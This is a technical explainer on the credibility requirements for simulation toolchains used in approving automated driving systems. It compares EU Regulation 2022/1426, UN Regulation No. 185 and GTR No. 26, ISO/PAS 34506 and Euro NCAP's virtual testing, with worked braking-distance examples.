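The first part of the handbook covers **management**. The OEM describes the changes in each release, records the internal review that accepted it, and stores every version that produced data for the approval. It must be able to trace each result to the version that produced it. A test record like the supplier's VR-0417, which lists version numbers for the simulator and the vehicle model, already contains much of this information.

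The competence rules apply to the people who validate the simulation and to those who use it. The OEM has to document their training and show how it applies the quality management standard ISO 9001 or something similar. The authority may not replace the OEM's judgement of the staff's expertise with its own. This protects companies from arbitrary refusals, but an assessor who thinks the engineers have misunderstood their tyre model has to prove it from their results.

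In the **data records**, the OEM documents the measurements it used for validation, the functions they cover, how it calibrated the models, and how noise or a low sampling rate affects the calibrated values. If a model contains random elements, the OEM has to state how much its results vary and be able to repeat a run exactly. A simulator whose pass/fail result changes with the load on the computer does not meet this requirement. An assessor should also check that the engineers did not tune the tyre model on the braking tests they use to validate it, since good agreement would then prove little.

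Under **scope and limits**, the OEM states its assumptions, the sources of uncertainty, and the scenarios in which it validated the simulation, with the limits of each parameter. These scenarios must be sufficient for the simulation to "perform in the same manner" outside them. This is probably the hardest requirement in Part 4. For example, measured stops at 80 and 100 km/h are good evidence for 90 km/h, weaker evidence for 130 km/h and almost none for ice. UN guidelines on testing automated vehicles, cited by Lambertenghi and colleagues, also recommend that manufacturers justify any extrapolation beyond the validation scenarios.

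#### Verification

Verification here means checking that the program implements its mathematical model correctly. It has three steps. In code verification, engineers look for programming and logical errors, for example by comparing results with exact solutions. In calculation verification, they estimate numerical errors. A simple simulator might move the car forward by its old speed times the time step h and only then reduce the speed. In a stop from speed v, this overestimates the braking distance by about

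v · h / 2

At 130 km/h, the error is 18 centimetres with a 10-millisecond time step and 1.8 metres with a 100-millisecond step. Engineers can find such an error by halving the step and seeing how much the distance changes.

The third step, sensitivity analysis, identifies the parameters that most influence the result. In the earlier formula for braking distance, d = v² / (2μg), a 1 per cent increase in speed lengthens the distance by about 2 per cent, while the same increase in friction shortens it by about 1 per cent. Friction still deserves more attention, because engineers know the speed quite precisely, but the grip of a wet road can easily differ by 10 per cent from the assumed value.

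#### Validation and uncertainty

For validation, the regulation gives examples of what engineers can compare with the real world, such as detection rates, speeds over time or the moment when braking begins. They can do this at four levels:

1. Single parts, such as the radar model or the brake model.
2. The vehicle model together with the simulated environment.
3. The sensor model together with the simulated environment.
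4. The integrated system, with sensors, environment and the influence of the vehicle's motion.

The fourth level is the most informative, but under the regulation, validation "may consist of one or more" of the levels. Taken literally, this wording would allow an OEM to validate only the parts. An authority probably should not accept this for a simulation of complete drives.

Finally, the OEM has to estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate how much this uncertainty affects the results. It should separate uncertainty that it can only estimate, such as natural variation between roads, from uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce. Depending on the result, it has to add a safety margin.

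In the wet-road example, suppose that the simulated car brakes with a friction value of 0.5 and stops after 133 metres, 10 metres before the lorry. Measurements on the route show that the true friction value lies between 0.45 and 0.55, so the braking distance could be anywhere from 121 to 148 metres. At 0.45, the car needs 15 metres more than in the simulation and hits the lorry. The run should therefore count as a pass only if the simulated car stops at least 15 metres before the lorry, and other uncertainties will increase this margin.

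### A criticality step borrowed from ISO 26262

The OEM does not have to produce all this for every program it owns. Part 4 first requires it to assess how critical each model and tool is, and says that the approach derives from the tool qualification in ISO 26262. The assessment considers two things: the consequences for human safety, for which the severity classes of ISO 26262 can serve, and how strongly the simulated results influence the automated driving system. It leads to one of three outcomes, here with likely examples:

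| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Full credibility assessment | 40,000 simulated sensor faults that go directly into the safety case |
| Assessor decides | Simulated cut-ins that help engineers choose which ones to drive on the track |
| No credibility assessment | Nightly runs that only help programmers find mistakes early |

The tool confidence level in ISO 26262 also depends on how likely the team is to notice a tool error. The EU regulation does not list this factor, but an OEM that repeats its simulated tests on the track could still argue that the simulation has little influence on the final decision, which would have much the same effect.

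Part 4 also has no table like the one for tool confidence levels, so two assessors could place the same simulator in different classes.

### Models that come from suppliers

If the OEM's simulation relies on inputs from outside its team, such as a supplier's compiled brake model, Part 4 requires the OEM to explain what it has done to support its confidence in the "quality and integrity" of those inputs. The supplier doesn't have to disclose the model's internals.

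The paragraph that changed in March 2026 concerns the OEM's safety management more generally. It requires the OEM to have arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, manufacturing or operating the system. These may include contracts, clear interfaces or a quality management system.

An explanation such as "The supplier is certified to ISO 9001" provides no evidence about the brake model. The OEM could make a much stronger case by sending the same pressure requests to the compiled model and to the real brake unit on a HIL rig, and publishing the largest difference in the handbook. The development interface agreement should cover the supplier's validation data as well as the model's version number, because a supplier has little reason to provide the data after the contract is signed.

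Some industry groups are working on common formats. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) describes the content of a handbook for a single sensor model within its simulator. TechWorks expects similar documents for every other element. A radar supplier could write such a handbook once and give it to several customers, who would still have to check that it covers their car and roads.

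### UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a global framework for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It has two related texts because countries regulate cars under two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to the 1998 Agreement, which also includes countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

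Neither text binds a manufacturer yet. As of early December 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 is legally still a draft. The UN Secretary-General notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months (United Nations, 2026). It would then enter into force on adoption, at the end of January 2027, but would not apply in countries that objected or gave notice that they would not begin to apply it on that date.

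A GTR takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 Agreement is expected to start a process to incorporate all or part of the GTR. A member that finds it cannot must explain why in writing. In January 2026, China's representative told a UN working party that China's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

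#### What the UN texts require of simulations

The UN texts depend less on fixed tests than earlier vehicle rules do. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes one of the drafting group's chairs, who said the texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary, also stresses the safety case and notes that the GTR prescribes no single performance metric.

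The GTR requires manufacturers to validate their systems by virtual tests, track tests and real-world tests. They must ensure that the test environments, including virtual tools, meet "strict credibility criteria" (UN News, 2026). An amendment to the GTR text, tabled on 10 June 2026 and recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), adds a requirement to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the whole set of programs and models that a team uses together) and identify its limitations.

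The words "each toolchain" matter for the motorway system because the OEM may have one simulation with ideal sensors for cut-ins and another with a detailed radar model for steel gantries. A single description of both could lead the assessor to think that the 40,000 runs on the first also tested the radar. Separate descriptions make it clear that those runs used ideal sensors.

#### Confirmatory tests

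An assessor can run confirmatory tests after examining the manufacturer's evidence. The June amendment clarifies that the GTR's detailed rules for confirmatory track tests apply when an assessor conducts such tests or when they are required. A country that adopts the GTR therefore still has to decide how often to conduct or require them.

A guidance document will explain how to choose and run the tests, and experts discussed several versions of it in 2026. In April the European Commission proposed that assessors derive the scenarios from the system's description, its operational design domain and the claims in the safety case. The assessors could test within the domain, at its boundary or outside it. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, confirmatory tests could also be virtual if they stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain.

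SAE also proposed, according to GlobalAutoRegs, that an authority could identify scenarios missing from the manufacturer's tests and request evidence on them under agreed protocols. For example, it could request evidence on an overturned lorry if the scenario catalogue had omitted one. Another SAE proposal says confirmatory tests should verify that the manufacturer's testing is "accurate", replacing "trustworthy" in an earlier version. GlobalAutoRegs reports that this proposal makes an exception for real-world tests that nobody can repeat exactly. "Accurate" is the better word because an assessor can measure accuracy by comparing two results, whereas trustworthiness is a judgement about the company.

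The final guidance may differ from these proposals. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) shows that the May draft covered simulation credibility and confirmatory tests. The World Forum may adopt the document in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so UN Regulation No. 185 could be in force for several weeks before the official guidance exists. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, so a company should not build its simulation process around the exact wording of the first version.

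### ISO's specification for whole toolchains

ISO/PAS 34506:2026 is a voluntary specification for assessing the credibility of a virtual toolchain in terms of performance, process and usage. "PAS" stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full standard.

The emergency stop shows why performance, process and usage all need to be assessed. Performance concerns the results, such as whether simulated and measured braking distances agree. Process concerns how the company builds and maintains the toolchain. If engineers update the tyre model without repeating the comparison, the earlier agreement is not evidence that the new version is accurate. Usage concerns what the toolchain is used for and who uses it. Even a well-maintained toolchain that accurately predicts stops on wet asphalt gives unreliable results if somebody uses it for ice.

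The specification excludes the assessment of individual models, which fits its purpose because a pass in the safety case comes from the complete toolchain. But if the simulated car stops 12 metres too early, the overall comparison reveals the error without showing whether the tyres, the brakes or the sensor delay caused it. The OEM also can't validate every combination of parts from scratch each time a supplier changes one. It therefore needs evidence about individual models too, and has to take the method from elsewhere, such as the first level of validation in the EU regulation.

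### Euro NCAP's comparison with real tests

Euro NCAP, which publishes star ratings for the safety of new cars in Europe, has a much more concrete procedure. It covers crash avoidance functions such as automatic emergency braking and does not approve automated driving. Manufacturers can use virtual tests to help predict how their cars will score. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), version 1.0, sets out the rules and applies from January 2026. Euro NCAP has separate protocols for the physical tests and revises them independently. The one for frontal collisions, *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), reached version 1.2 in July.

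Euro NCAP divides each scenario into a grid. For a car approaching a stationary vehicle, one axis is the speed, from 10 to 50 km/h, and the other is how far the two vehicles overlap. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Qualify the model.** The manufacturer writes a dossier on the simulation, the models and the sensors. It also compares virtual and physical tests for prescribed corner cases of the grid and, in most scenario groups, a few others.
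2. **Predict the results.** It simulates the tests and submits a predicted colour, which stands for a level of performance, for the grid cells.
3. **Spot-check the predictions.** Euro NCAP randomly selects cells after it has received the predictions. The manufacturer supplies the simulated data for these cells, and Euro NCAP tests the real car.
4. **Compare.** A server calculates how well each pair agrees. At least 75 per cent of the spot checks in a scenario group have to meet the criteria. Otherwise Euro NCAP does not accept the simulation dossier for that group.
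5. **Simulate again if necessary.** The manufacturer may get another chance if the comparison fails.

Euro NCAP chooses the cells after it receives the predictions, so a manufacturer cannot tune its model to the tests in advance. The fifth step weakens this safeguard if the manufacturer can adjust its model to the published mismatches. In that case, Euro NCAP should check the new simulation with newly drawn cells.

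#### How close the results have to be

The table shows the permitted differences between a physical test and its simulation. Euro NCAP prints all these values in square brackets, which means it still has to confirm them with more data.

| Scenario group | Time to collision when automatic braking starts | Time to collision at the warning | Remaining distance | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving towards another road user | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | ±1.0 m | ±1.0 m/s |
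| Turning | ±0.2 s | ±0.2 s | – | ±1.0 m/s |
| Crossing traffic | ±0.25 s | ±0.5 s | – | ±1.0 m/s |

For emergency lane keeping, the distance to the edge of the lane may differ by up to 0.2 metres. In the other three groups, the car's acceleration curves must also score at least 0.5 for similarity under ISO/TS 18571.

The separate limits complement one another because a simulation can meet the limit on when braking starts and still miss the one on impact speed. Suppose a car drives at 50 km/h towards a stationary vehicle and brakes at 8 m/s². In the simulation, braking starts one second before the expected collision, and the car stops 1.8 metres short. In the physical test, braking starts 0.2 seconds later, which is just within the limit, but the car hits the target at 3.9 metres per second (14 km/h).

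Part of the grid lacks that protection. The server shifts the simulated curve in time before calculating the similarity score, so that braking starts at the same moment in both tests. This does no harm in the standard range, because the first column of the table limits the braking time. But in the extended range the score is the only criterion, so a simulated car could brake half a second earlier than the real one, or 6.9 metres at 50 km/h, and still match. The time-aligned trajectories of Cui and colleagues have the same weakness. Euro NCAP could remove it by applying the limit on braking time to the extended range too.

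The 75 per cent rule is also fairly generous when there are few spot checks. In a group of eight, for example, six have to match. A model that matches reality in only 60 per cent of all cells would pass about 32 per cent of the time, and one that matches in 90 per cent would pass about 96 per cent of the time. The rule filters out bad simulations more reliably when Euro NCAP tests more cells.

#### What "perfect perception" leaves untested

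The manufacturer may assume perfect perception in its simulation. Euro NCAP defines this as every object in the sensors' idealised field of view having a "100% existence probability" and appearing once it has been classified. The virtual sensors need the same positions, opening angles and ranges as the real ones. The simulation can therefore show that a pedestrian steps into the camera's view too late for the car to stop, but not that the camera fails to recognise a pedestrian in clear view.

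A simulated radar with perfect perception also produces no false objects. It never reports a steel gantry as a stopped vehicle, for example, so a simulation run cannot reveal the unwanted braking that such an error can cause.

The spot checks partly make up for this, since the real car has to detect the targets with its own sensors. If its camera recognises a target too late, the braking times will differ from the simulated ones. But the checks use standard targets under prescribed conditions, so they provide little evidence of how the car handles an overturned lorry or a low sun. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that Euro NCAP's qualification supports only a bounded assessment. That is enough to rate these scenarios, but an OEM should not use the same qualification in the motorway system's safety case as evidence that its simulation is credible in general.

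### The four approaches compared

| | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | ISO/PAS 34506 | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Fully automated vehicles in three uses | Automated driving systems | Virtual toolchains | Crash avoidance functions |
| Main evidence | Simulation handbook | Safety case; scope and limits of each toolchain | Performance, process and usage | Dossier and predicted results |
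| Accuracy | Manufacturer sets and justifies the tolerance | Credibility criteria for test environments | Part of performance | Fixed but provisional tolerances |
| Check by outsiders | Authority conducts or witnesses a minimum set of physical tests | Confirmatory tests, perhaps also virtual | Depends on who uses the document | Random physical spot checks |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force | No. 185: objection period still running; GTR: awaits national law | Published | In use since January |

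An OEM can reuse much of its evidence. For example, a comparison of simulated braking distances with track measurements belongs in the simulation handbook, supports the safety case and counts towards performance under the ISO specification. But one body may accept a simulation that another does not. Euro NCAP's standard grid for stationary vehicles ends at 50 km/h, so acceptance on that grid would not cover the motorway system, which operates at 130 km/h.

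### Declarations, and parts that do not add up

In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) raise two objections to the whole approach. They work at the French research institute IRT SystemX and at companies including Renault and Stellantis. They compared five frameworks: the EU regulation and one each from NASA, the industry association prostep ivip, IRT SystemX itself and research on model maturity.

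Their first objection is that credibility remains "largely declarative". Developers report on their own work, and outsiders have few ways to verify the reports, especially when a model comes from a supplier. The second is that a simulation built from credible models is not necessarily credible, because errors may accumulate even when each model stays within its permitted error.

The motorway system illustrates the second objection well. In the simulation, it recognises a stationary lorry on a wet road at 160 metres and begins to brake after half a second:

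| Part | Simulated | Real | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range at which the sensors recognise the lorry | 160 m | 152 m (5% less) | 8.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 3.6 m |
| Friction | 0.50 | 0.475 (5% less) | 7.0 m |

An assessor might accept each of these errors by itself, but together they lose the real car 18.6 metres. The simulated car stops only 9 metres before the lorry, so the real car would need almost 10 metres more road than it has.

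Barbedienne and colleagues suggest measuring how much each part influences the result of interest. One technique, the Morris method, changes the parameters one at a time from several random starting points. It needs r(p + 1) runs for p parameters and r starting points, so 40 parameters and ten starting points take 410 runs, or about three and a half hours at 30 seconds each. It ranks the parameters by influence but doesn't measure precisely how they interact, and more exact methods need far more runs.

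The paper acknowledges that such methods examine parameters, not whole models. If a compiled brake model has 15 parameters that each have a small effect on the result, the analysis does not show how much the brake model as a whole affects it. Nor can anyone vary a parameter that the model lacks. Before Solmaz's team found the camera's 300-millisecond delay, the team's simulation had no such delay to vary.

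Both objections are sound, but they have less force for approval under the EU regulation. Although Barbedienne and colleagues write that all five frameworks were designed for standalone models, the regulation lists the integrated system among its levels of validation and requires the manufacturer to propagate uncertainties through the toolchain. The paper adds that reference data for an assembled simulation are often unavailable, particularly early in design. By the time of approval the finished car exists, so the manufacturer can get these data by driving it. The regulation's weakness is that the manufacturer may choose a lower level of validation, but an authority can correct this by insisting on validation of the integrated system.

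#### How far confirmatory tests help

A confirmatory test with a real car answers the second objection for the scenario tested, because all the errors are present together. In the example above, one wet-road stop would reveal the missing 18.6 metres. The test also answers part of the first objection, since the assessor no longer depends on the manufacturer's description.

A physical test checks the simulation only if someone compares their results. If the real car stops safely in front of the target, the authority knows the car can handle this case. But the authority learns nothing about the simulator unless the OEM has also submitted a simulated result. Regulators could adopt Euro NCAP's sequence, in which the manufacturer submits its predictions before the assessor selects the tests.

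The number of tests also limits what an assessor can conclude. If an assessor repeats 20 randomly chosen simulated runs and all of them match, up to 14 per cent of the remaining runs could still be wrong, at 95 per cent confidence. Assessors will often choose difficult scenarios instead, which is a better way to find errors, but the results can't then be used to estimate how common errors are.

Virtual confirmatory tests are weaker still. An assessor who runs a new cut-in on the OEM's own toolchain can find out whether the OEM left out an awkward scenario or misreported a result, dishonestly or otherwise. But if the toolchain overestimates grip, the assessor's run will contain the same error, so these tests don't address the accumulation of errors.

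In countries without type approval, it is uncertain whether anyone will run such tests before the cars are on the road. In the United States, NHTSA mostly intervenes after deployment. In comments on the draft GTR, Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, welcomed the safety case but warned that without independent assessment it could become an unreviewed self-attestation. It asked NHTSA either to provide for evaluation by the agency itself or to require assessment by independent experts. The warning also applies to the credibility of the simulations in the safety case, which are harder for an outsider to judge than a braking test.

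### Virtual tests in other UN regulations

Credibility rules are spreading beyond fully automated driving. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, already has an annex on the credibility of virtual toolchains (text on EUR-Lex). The annex's title is almost identical to that of Part 4 in the EU regulation.

In 2026, UN experts began to discuss a common approach to virtual testing for other vehicle regulations. France reported on a workshop held on 7 May with up to 55 participants, including associations of carmakers, suppliers and tyre makers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), most participants wanted to adapt the rules in the new regulation on automated driving systems for general use, rather than those in UN Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking. They favoured placing the adapted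 rules in Mutual Resolution No. 1, a UN document that can serve both the 1958 and the 1998 Agreement.

This would spare carmakers from proving the same tyre model credible under different rules for each regulation, but it would leave open how good the model has to be. The participants still had to agree on uncertainties, safety margins, credibility levels and the skills auditors need. They agreed that virtual testing should remain an alternative to physical testing, so a manufacturer with a poor simulator could still test its car on a track. France planned a second workshop for 25 September.
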